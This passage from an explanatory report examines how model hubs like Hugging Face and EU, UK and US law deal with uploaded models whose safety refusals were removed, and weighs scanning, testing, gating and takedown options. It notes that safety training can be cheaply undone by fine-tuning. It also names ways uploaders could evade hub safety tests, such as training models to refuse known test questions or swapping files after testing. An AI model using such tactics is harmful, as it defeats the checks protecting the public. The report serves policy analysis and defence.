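AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project's web page, reports that a prototype ran against real Spaces in August and automatically found some that could produce such images. The researchers gave no count or error rates, so it's unclear how much human checking the results would need. But the prototype weakens the claim of impossibility, because Hugging Face may be able to find many of the apps that produce these images even if it can't inspect every request.

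### What has NVIDIA's purchase changed?

On 3 September 2026, the chip company NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has been asking how it would affect competition. Officials want to know whether it would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

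NVIDIA's announcement contains little about moderation. NVIDIA promises that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer, and lists safety and model evaluation among the things that NVIDIA's engineering could help improve. It gives no new rule, budget or date for either.

Artificial Studio (2026), a company that sells AI tools, reports that NVIDIA made a more specific commitment in its filing with the US securities regulator. NVIDIA reportedly promised to keep the platform open in line with existing practices, including letting users upload and download the models they choose. Removing prohibited models is also an existing practice, so the promise wouldn't stop Hugging Face from enforcing its policy, but it might make NVIDIA reluctant to approve a much stricter one.

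The content policy had not changed seven weeks after the announcement, judging by ConductAtlas's last check. Hugging Face removed the cyber model about a month after the announcement, but nothing in Stokel-Walker's account suggests that NVIDIA was involved. Similar models were still online in November.

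## What does the law require of hubs and of people who modify models?

Hugging Face can decide how strictly to enforce its own content policy, but it must follow the law. The most detailed rules are European. The EU's AI Act regulates people who develop and release AI, and its Digital Services Act regulates websites that host what other people upload. The AI Act applies to providers who put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

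### When does a modifier become a provider?

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer. Providers must document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

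The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out who has these duties. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

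Most derivatives fall far below that threshold, as the invented Larkfield-8B shows. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. If Larkfield trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it used 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

| Change to Larkfield-8B | Training computation | Share of the threshold |
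|---|---|---|
| The schoolteacher's fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.0002% |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 100% |
| Merging, compressing or directly editing the weights | Little or none | About 0% |

The teacher would need about 500,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure may instead use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. To reach the lower of these, the teacher would still need about 690 billion tokens.

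The threshold is high for a good reason. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many European businesses modify existing models, and argued that a small change shouldn't bring the full set of obligations. The high threshold protects people like a schoolteacher who turns a model into a homework helper.

But the threshold is based on training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes very little. Someone who removes them can therefore stay far below the threshold, while a team that spends months teaching a model Finnish might exceed it. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the AI Office could try to argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder, because it says modifiers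 become providers only in exceptional circumstances and uses the one-third test to identify those circumstances. The guidelines aren't legally binding, however, so a court could read the Act differently.

Even a modifier who passes the threshold needs to provide documentation, a data summary and a copyright policy only for the added computation and data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model without systemic risk, none of these duties requires the modifier to keep the original refusals or test whether they still work.

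According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the guidelines treat the developer who puts a model on the market as its provider, even if it is stored in another company's repository. A hub therefore doesn't become the provider by storing a model.

### What open-source developers don't have to do

Providers of open models have fewer duties under Article 53 of the Act if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, and don't make money from it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

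These conditions could discourage developers from restricting harmful uses. Larkfield's licence forbids fraud, so it may not count as free and open-source. Larkfield might then have to write documentation that a competitor with an Apache 2.0 licence could skip.

Another exemption covers AI systems, which are complete products such as apps. The Act mostly doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, but the bans in Article 5 still apply to them. The ban on undressing apps therefore covers someone who releases one for free with all its code.

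### The EU ban on intimate and abuse imagery

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission hadn't proposed the ban, but the EU's member states and Parliament added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), after the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images on the social network X. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

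The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes two situations in which a provider breaks the ban by releasing a system. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, as with an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. In the second, the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. An unfiltered image editor could qualify even if its maker intended it for removing backgrounds. AI Forensics' tests of popular editing models suggest that forbidden outputs are easy to foresee.

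The second situation is easy to overlook. The final text also makes a provider responsible for what a system can readily do without safeguards, whatever its purpose, although an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority said in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) that the measure was about a system's intended purpose and use rather than the technology itself.

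Who is responsible for a modified open model will depend largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. If a developer releases an image model with a working filter and somebody else retrains it to produce nude images of real people, the retraining probably counts as significant, which would make that person responsible. If users can switch off the filter by deleting one line of code, the developer has a weaker defence, because safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways around them. The regulation's introductory text also requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or learn about, but only in ways that are reasonable for how they released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. A developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but could publish a safer version.

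The ban has several limits:

- It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material, so it doesn't apply to a language model that writes malware or scam messages. Most safety-removed language models fall outside it.
- It doesn't cover consensual images, cartoons, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. A picture of a politician in lingerie might therefore be lawful under this rule.
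- The person must be identifiable, but doesn't have to be famous. A face can be enough.
- A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, and the Act's definition of a deployer, its term for a user, leaves out personal, non-professional use.

Because of the last limit, the AI Act probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, though criminal law may apply. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that, from 2027, an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise creating such images and then making them public.

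People who test whether systems can produce abuse imagery also need legal protection, since a test may produce illegal material. The ban on abuse-imagery systems makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, and the regulation gives testing whether a system complies with the ban as an example. A hub that wanted to run such tests would have to check the law in each country where it operates.

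### Does the ban apply to a hub?

The ban most clearly applies to whoever provides the tool. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. It defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time. Someone who uploads an undressing app to a hub usually does both of these things, and the hub does neither.

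An app on Hugging Face Spaces is an AI system, because visitors can submit a picture and get one back. Its author would normally be the provider. Hugging Face doesn't seem to become a provider just by supplying the computers and being able to switch the app off, but it would be the provider of any app it developed and published itself.

The law is less clear about downloadable weights, even for the uploader. The ban mentions only AI systems, while other parts of the Act also mention general-purpose models. A deepfake adapter can't run without a base model, so its maker could argue that it is only a component. A regulator could answer that an adapter named after an actress and built for a pornographic base model has one obvious purpose, and that lawmakers clearly had downloadable releases in mind when they mentioned open source.

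AI Forensics has argued that the EU and UK bans mainly target finished apps, according to Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026), a Czech report. The underlying models could stay on hubs, where anyone could use them to build another app. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the EU ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle how the ban applies to model weights.

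Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. It was too early to tell whether the ban would work, but uploaders in countries without a regulator have little reason to worry about enforcement yet.

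### What must a hub do after a complaint?

The Digital Services Act covers services that store information for their users and sets further rules for those that also make it public. Model hubs do both, and a repository of weights is stored information just as a photograph is. Every platform must remove illegal content once aware of it, as Seck and Maier explain, but the Act doesn't require general monitoring of what people upload.

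Suppose an actress finds an adapter that generates nude images of her:

1. She sends the hub a notice with the adapter's address and the reasons she thinks it is illegal.
2. If a careful host could see from the notice that the adapter is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the hub counts as knowing about it.
3. The hub must then act quickly to remove the adapter or block access to it. If it doesn't, it loses the Act's protection from liability for that upload.
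4. If it removes the adapter, it must give the uploader its reasons, and the uploader can challenge the decision.

A hub that loses protection is liable only if a court finds that it has broken another law, such as a national privacy law.

The second step depends on whether the adapter is illegal. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an illegal activity, such as an advertisement for a banned product. An adapter whose release breaks the new AI Act ban would probably count as illegal content, so the ban can affect a hub even though the hub isn't the provider. If courts decide that adapters aren't AI systems, the actress would have to rely on another law, such as her right to control her own image.

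A complaint about a language model whose safeguards have been removed would probably fail at the same step. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act makes it illegal to publish a model without refusals, so proving that the model answers harmful requests wouldn't show that the hub must remove it. The hub could still remove the model under its own policy. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, which supports AI Forensics' argument that Hugging Face should consistently enforce its existing rules. This requirement doesn't help with a model that those rules don't clearly forbid.

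The liability protection may not fully cover apps that run on a hub. It covers information that the hub stores for someone else, which includes an app's code, but an image that the app generates on the hub's own computers fits that description less well. Courts could treat the hub as a passive host of the author's code or as a more active participant.

The largest platforms have additional duties. If the Commission designates a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as a very large online platform, the service must assess and reduce the risks from its design every year. These could include the risk that its search and ranking features help people find undressing tools. On 2 December the Commission sent the first enforcement requests to large distributors of this sort, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they limit the spread of undressing apps.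 The announcement did not mention any model hubs. A policy manager at the human rights organisation Witness called for oversight of the whole distribution chain, and 81 members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to investigate platforms and advertisers as well as AI providers.

### United Kingdom

British law already makes it an offence to create or share sexual images of someone without their consent, and newer offences cover the tools. In February 2025, the government introduced a bill that would set a prison sentence of up to five years for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. It later promised a similar ban on tools that digitally undress people in images. According to Transformer, legislation against distributing tools for sexual deepfakes had passed by June 2026 but had not yet been implemented.

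An offence of supplying a tool could be easier to apply to weights than the EU ban is, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that an adapter is a complete AI system. It could also cover a person who re-uploads somebody else's adapter. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose image model, since the maker could say the model was designed for something else. Whether a hub counts as supplying the tools it hosts would probably depend on what it knew about them.

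### United States

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required websites that mainly publish users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A hub like Hugging Face may well count as such a website. However, the duty covers images and video, not model weights. The actress could probably have a sample image removed from an adapter's page while the adapter itself stayed online.

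Victims who sue a hub would also face Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An uploaded model seems to count as such information. A picture generated by a hosted app is harder to classify, because Section 230 doesn't protect a site for content it helped to create. The law is unsettled on whether a hub helps to create a picture when its computers run someone else's model at a visitor's request. Section 230 doesn't protect a hub from federal criminal charges. It does protect sites that in good faith remove material they find objectionable, so a hub that wants stricter rules has some legal protection.

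California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but it mainly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Chae and colleagues note. Training Larkfield-8B would have taken about 1/140 of that threshold. Removing the refusals of a model above the threshold would take only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so the law gives little basis for regulating the person who modifies it.

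Legal demands also work better on some models than on others. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, which gives the authorities a company to contact. Small models can run on home computers. Developers can also release weights without a hub. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it.

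### Who has which duties?

The table compares the rules in the EU, the UK and the US. It marks the UK tool offences as pending because they had not taken effect as of the last report, in June 2026.

| Actor | Main duties | What the actor doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | EU documentation, copyright and training-data duties, with extra ones for systemic risk; EU imagery ban; California disclosure for the largest models | Prevent others from removing refusals, unless the systemic-risk duties or imagery ban require it |
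| Modifier | EU provider duties above the one-third threshold; EU imagery ban for a system they release; UK tool offences (pending) | Test a typical text model's refusals, or disclose that they removed them |
| Redistributor | Possibly the EU imagery ban; UK tool offences (pending) | Document or test compressed copies of text models |
| Hub | EU removal of illegal content after notice; US removal of intimate images within 48 hours, if it qualifies | Search all uploads, test models or verify declared parents |

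People who redistribute text models have the fewest legal duties. Compressing a model involves little or no training, so even an account with thousands of compressed copies would stay below the EU threshold. A copy of a safety-removed language model isn't illegal content just because it answers harmful requests, so the hub wouldn't have to delete it after a complaint. The base model may also have a permissive licence, which leaves the original developer with nothing to enforce. Criminal law still applies to a redistributor who knowingly helps someone commit a crime, but that is hard to prove when the account offers the same files to everyone.

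## What could hubs do about high-risk uploads?

Hubs can legally host most language models whose safeguards have been removed, so what happens to these models depends mainly on the hubs. A hub could require more information from uploaders, test models, limit who can download them, or remove them and their copies. Hugging Face already automatically scans every upload for malicious code, and the errors in such scans give some idea of how a check on model behaviour might perform.

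### Scanning for malicious code

The main concern is pickle, a file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. When someone loads a pickle file, their computer follows the instructions to rebuild the model, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command. Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan, which compares the functions a file would call with lists of safe and dangerous ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several hubs and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning.

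*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. They also ran PickleScan on those 21 files and on 685 other benign files that had no valid result, and it wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25.1%).

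That group may be unusual, so the rate for the whole site could be lower. A separate comparison in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 benign files (6.3%) and missed 5 of 84 malicious ones. All 16 false alarms came from one function that ordinary models routinely use.

Newer scanners examine what a file does with a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner works through the instructions without executing the dangerous ones. In a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones, though the researchers built the benchmark themselves. The scanner in *I Don't Care How You Hide It* instead loads the model and monitors what happens. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 files labeled malicious. One of those 37 contained no malicious code and 23 did nothing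 malicious when they ran, so the number of real misses may be closer to 13.

Checking a model's behaviour is harder than scanning its files for malicious code. A code scanner looks for operations that a model file shouldn't need, such as running a system command. The weights of a model that doesn't refuse requests are numbers, like any other model's, so the hub has to run the model to see how it answers. The result depends on which requests the hub sends and who judges the answers. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, call AI systems one of the trickiest challenges in platform governance.

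Uploaders can address the risk of malicious code by switching from pickle to a format such as Safetensors, which holds only data, but no file format stops a model from answering harmful requests.

### Required card fields

Most derivatives' cards don't mention whether the modification affected refusals. A hub could decline to publish a derivative until its uploader answers three questions: which models it came from, whether the uploader meant to weaken refusals, and whether anyone has tested the modified model. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer. The schoolteacher could answer these questions in a minute, whereas the full safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would take days of testing.

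Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes a more demanding version in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. For models that meet certain criteria, a hub could review the documentation against a public checklist before publishing them. Partnership on AI acknowledges that this would slow down developers, who often upload unfinished work and improve it in public, and that a hub that approves models in advance starts to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. Reviewing every upload this way would also be impractical. At five minutes each, 4,500 uploads a day would take 375 hours, a full day's work for about 47 people.

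Someone who removes a model's refusals and leaves the model card blank currently breaks no documentation rule. If hubs required uploaders to state whether they had removed refusals, that person would have to disclose the removal or make a false statement, which a hub could penalise without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. The requirement would do little about refusals lost by accident, because uploaders who don't know about the loss would give the wrong answer in good faith.

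### Licence and parent checks

When the teacher selected Apache 2.0 for Tutor, the upload form did not warn that Larkfield's terms had to stay attached. A hub could fill in the parent's licence automatically, attach its use policy, and ask for a reason if the uploader chooses looser terms. Chae and colleagues suggest that hub software could carry information about a model's heritage through each round of fine-tuning and redistribution, and that model cards could have cryptographic signatures. Partnership on AI adds that hubs could list the licences whose terms are clear enough to act on.

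These checks would take few resources and would catch careless mistakes. They need an override, since a developer may have given an uploader separate permission. They don't work if the uploader leaves the parent field empty, unless the hub compares the weights with those of known base models.

### Automatic safety tests

Tests can reveal that a model is missing safeguards, whether it lost them by accident or its uploader secretly removed them. Testing takes time, so the hub needs a rule for choosing which models to test. Chae and colleagues suggest basing the obligations for a model on its training computation, benchmark performance or scale of deployment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates, so an uploader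 couldn't get lenient treatment for a very capable model by calling it educational.

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture or tools. A hub could similarly treat every new set of weights as untested. Otherwise an uploader could pass the test with a cautious model and then replace the files.

Uploaders could also train a model to refuse well-known test questions, so the hub would have to keep its questions private and change them regularly. If the hub tested only models with many downloads, uploaders could spread downloads over many repositories to avoid testing. The hub could make that harder by adding up downloads across all copies of a model.

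Publishing that a model complied with 95% of harmful requests would warn some readers, but it would also attract people who want a model that will answer such requests. The hub could instead send the exact results to the uploader and show visitors only a broad category.

A hub can continuously check apps that run on its own computers. According to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, AI Forensics recommended that Hugging Face filter requests and screen generated images across the platform. Partnership on AI similarly says services should monitor models they run online.

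### How much testing would this take?

The repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample all appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The sample averages about 835 new popular repositories a month, compared with about 135,000 uploads of all kinds (4,500 a day).

The estimates below assume that installing a model takes ten minutes, as Lin and colleagues estimated, and that collecting 400 answers takes another 20 minutes (200 requests, each sent once with and once without an instruction to refuse unsafe requests). They also assume that a suitable machine costs $3 an hour, that the tests flag 10% of models, and that a person spends 20 minutes on each flagged model. The middle row also assumes that 5% of uploads derive from the most capable base models.

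| Models tested | Models a month | Machine hours | Computing cost | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New popular repositories | 835 | 418 | $1,250 | 28 |
| The same, plus derivatives of the most capable base models | 7,585 | 3,793 | $11,400 | 253 |
| Every upload | 135,000 | 67,500 | $202,500 | 4,500 |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. The largest models need many processors at once, which would raise the cost in the middle row in particular. Many uploads are image or speech models, which need different tests. The figure of 835 also leaves out older models that become popular later.

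Testing new popular models would take roughly one machine and less than a week of one person's time each month, so cost is a weak reason to leave them untested. Testing every upload would require about 94 machines running continuously and 28 full-time reviewers, mostly to examine models that hardly anyone downloads.

### Gating by risk

At present, anyone can anonymously download most models whose safeguards have been removed. Depending on the risk, hubs could require a click, a login, proof of identity or manual approval before a download.

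Tse and colleagues' framework, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, divides models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green, and developers can release it openly, if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. Yellow models need a staged or restricted release, with precautions by both the developer and the hub. Developers should withhold red models. Tse and colleagues consider hubs the natural place for identity checks, because developers no longer know who is using a model once they release it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users with approved purposes, as some medical databases are.

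Weaker gates inconvenience users less. For example, Chae and colleagues propose that people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it. But the version of GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found in November already required users to accept conditions, and clicking to accept is unlikely to stop anyone looking for a model without safeguards. Identity checks would probably deter more people, but they would also collect personal data, interrupt automated downloads, and exclude some users who have no employer or university to vouch for them.

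Restricting access to a model works only if the hub also restricts copies, since anyone granted access could repost the files openly. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement relies on logins, so it works better on people who upload models than on people who download them.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. By early October, Hugging Face was already taking down a version without safeguards. The staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but it couldn't stop people from removing the safeguards once the weights were public.

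### Lower placement in search

A hub's search filters and popularity rankings can help people find models whose safeguards have been removed. The hub could keep these models out of its trending lists and default search results while leaving their pages available by direct link. Partnership on AI lists reduced visibility as one of the penalties for breaking a hub's rules. Chae and colleagues would instead reward good practice with safety badges, leaderboards that include safety, and better placement for well-documented models.

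Either approach takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it suits uncertain cases. Neither would affect someone who follows a link from a chat group or installs a model through another registry. Badges could also mislead users if a hub awarded them for long documentation, because an uploader can write a thorough model card for a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Uploaders may not notice when a hub ranks their models lower in search results. If the hub wrongly lowers a harmless project's ranking, the project could lose most of its audience without its maker knowing why, so the hub should tell uploaders when it lowers their models' rankings.

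### Finding and removing copies

Taking down one repository usually leaves compressed copies online under other accounts. A hub can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Partnership on AI recommends the same technique for checking training data against databases of known child sexual abuse material. But changing one number in a file changes its hash, so this method misses compressed or slightly altered copies.

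Comparing weights can find some of these copies, but it risks removing the wrong models. A model modified to remove refusals may be almost identical to its ordinary parent, so a loose match would also flag the parent and its harmless relatives. A strict match could miss compressed copies, because rounding the weights may change them more than removing the refusals did. The hub would therefore need to test a suspected copy before deleting it.

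Public archives can help hubs find high-risk uploads. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored to harmful services, examined an archive site that mainly stores its files on Hugging Face. The site's links led to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, uploaded by 424 accounts. Most of these repositories had no meaningful model card, so a keyword search would miss many of them, and users might never find and report them. Hugging Face could find them by following the archive's links.

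Removing files also doesn't stop uploaders from returning, since they may keep their accounts. Most of the uploaders in Transformer's deepfake investigation seem to have kept theirs. Suspending repeat offenders would help with the few accounts that publish hundreds of models, though anyone can register again under a new name.

### Notices, appeals and published figures

Hugging Face gave no public explanation for removing one cyber model and leaving similar ones online. A useful notice to the uploader would state which rule the model broke, what evidence the hub relied on, and what change would make the model acceptable. A different staff member would then hear any appeal.

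Partnership on AI recommends structured forms for reporting violations, secure channels for reporting incidents, and regularly published figures on violations and the action taken. The most informative figures would include the number of reports, the reasons for removals, how long removals took, the number of copies found and the share of decisions reversed. A hub that published only its total removals could look strict even if it missed most copies.

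This measure mainly addresses inconsistent enforcement. It takes staff time, and detailed explanations could help dishonest uploaders adjust their models just enough to pass. Publishing the criteria and cut-offs while keeping the test questions private would limit that problem.

### One upload from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield has released a larger model, Larkfield-70B, and a small security company fine-tunes it on reports of past cyberattacks and uploads the result as Larkfield-70B-Sentry. The hub uses the measure of effective dangerous capability described earlier, which multiplies a model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge by its compliance rate. The hub's published rules leave models scoring below 0.10 open, require identity checks for those from 0.10 to 0.50, and restrict those above 0.50 to vetted organisations. The model, the company and the cut-offs are invented.

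1. **Declared details.** The company names Larkfield-70B as the parent, keeps its licence, and states that it didn't try to weaken refusals. The hub's software confirms the parent from the weights. Because Larkfield-70B is on the hub's list of capable models, Sentry's page stays private until the hub has tested it.
2. **Test.** Sentry scores 71% on the knowledge test and answers 124 of 200 harmful requests (62%), so its effective capability is 0.71 × 0.62 = 0.44. The parent scored 72% and answered 5%, which gives 0.04. Fine-tuning has left Sentry's knowledge almost unchanged and removed most of its refusals.
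3. **Gate.** The hub publishes Sentry behind an identity check and leaves it out of recommended lists. Its notice to the company gives the scores and the types of request Sentry answered, but not the questions.
4. **Appeal.** The company argues that explaining how malware works is normal in its field. A second reviewer agrees about 40 of the requests and drops them from the test. Sentry answered 84 of the remaining 160 (52.5%), so its score falls to 0.37 and the gate stays.
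5. **New version.** The company trains Sentry on examples of refusals. The new version answers 16 of the 160 requests (10%) and scores 0.07, so the hub opens it to everyone. The old version remains gated for customers who need it.

With 200 requests, the margin of error on the first compliance rate is about seven percentage points. Sentry's score could therefore have been between 0.39 and 0.49, all within the gated range. A model that scored 0.11 would need a longer test, because chance alone could have put it above the threshold.

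The private period in the first step is also important because if the hub had waited until Sentry became popular, redistributors might already have posted compressed copies. Delaying every upload would annoy thousands of people, so this hub delays only derivatives of its most capable models. The teacher's much smaller Tutor would go online immediately, and the hub would test it only if many people downloaded it.

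### Can't determined users remove safeguards themselves?

*MAIAM* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 in computing. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can only hope to make harmful changes sufficiently difficult.

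The usual reply is that even a small obstacle deters people with less skill or patience. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Ordinary users don't modify weights, so they depend on models that a more skilled group has modified and shared.

The evidence for this reply is indirect. In the 10a Labs survey, application building seemed to correlate with ease of installation, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. IBTimes UK reported that many people who used AI Forensics' decoy apps typed plain requests, which suggests that demand isn't limited to experts. But the apps appeared to have no safeguards, so users had little reason to try anything more complicated.

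A hub could measure the effect of identity checks by adding them to some safety-removed models but not to similar ones, then comparing downloads across the hub and its known mirrors. This would show whether fewer people obtained the models, but not whether those who gave up would have done harm.

### Would uploads move elsewhere?

Good evidence supports this objection. Users copied thousands of models to Hugging Face when Civitai banned them, and many of the language models that Lin and colleagues studied were already on other platforms.

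Hubs could share fingerprints of the models they remove. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would fail wherever a hub refused to take part. The *Monet* figures suggest that it could still be useful, because the archived files were on Hugging Face, a large mainstream hub, and came from only 424 accounts. With Civitai's list of banned files, Hugging Face could have checked new uploads for exact copies.

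A model may also lose much of its audience when a large hub removes it, since smaller sites have fewer visitors and large files are expensive to host. But no one has published download figures from before and after a removal, so we can't tell how large the loss is.

### What about research and other lawful uses?

A ban on models without refusals would obstruct security testing, research on safeguards, and legal adult fiction. Tse and colleagues also point out that defenders can run open models on their own equipment during an attack, and that open weights make it easier to adapt AI to neglected languages. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules and safe harbours would reduce legal uncertainty for researchers, but offer no data.

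The Apertus developers and Z.AI both arranged vetted access for a few chosen partners, which is some evidence in its favour. But their experience doesn't show that a hub could fairly judge thousands of applications, many from students or independent researchers without institutional backing.

A tiered system reduces the number of people who need vetting. A small model for adult role-play, for example, would probably score low on tests of dangerous knowledge. The hub could leave it open and reserve identity checks for models that could give substantial help with an attack.

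### Would hubs gain too much power?

Hugging Face is already the main distributor of open models, and NVIDIA has agreed to buy it. A hub that tests models, sets cut-offs and hears appeals could favour its owner's products or suppress competitors. It could also remove lawful material because a government or payment company objected.

*MAIAM* considers having developers, regulators or an independent body assign models to tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority, but their rules tend to be coarse and slow to arrive. *MAIAM* favors an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify tiers from published evaluations. A hub could then apply the certified tier without choosing it. No such body currently certifies uploads to a hub, and one would struggle to keep up with thousands of derivatives a month unless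 it approved the test and let hubs run it.

Published criteria and appeals would limit a hub's power even without an outside body, especially at Hugging Face, whose terms currently let it remove almost anything. It is harder to say whether appeals protect uploaders in practice. Outsiders would need to know how many complaints Hugging Face upholds, and for whom, to judge whether the process is fair.
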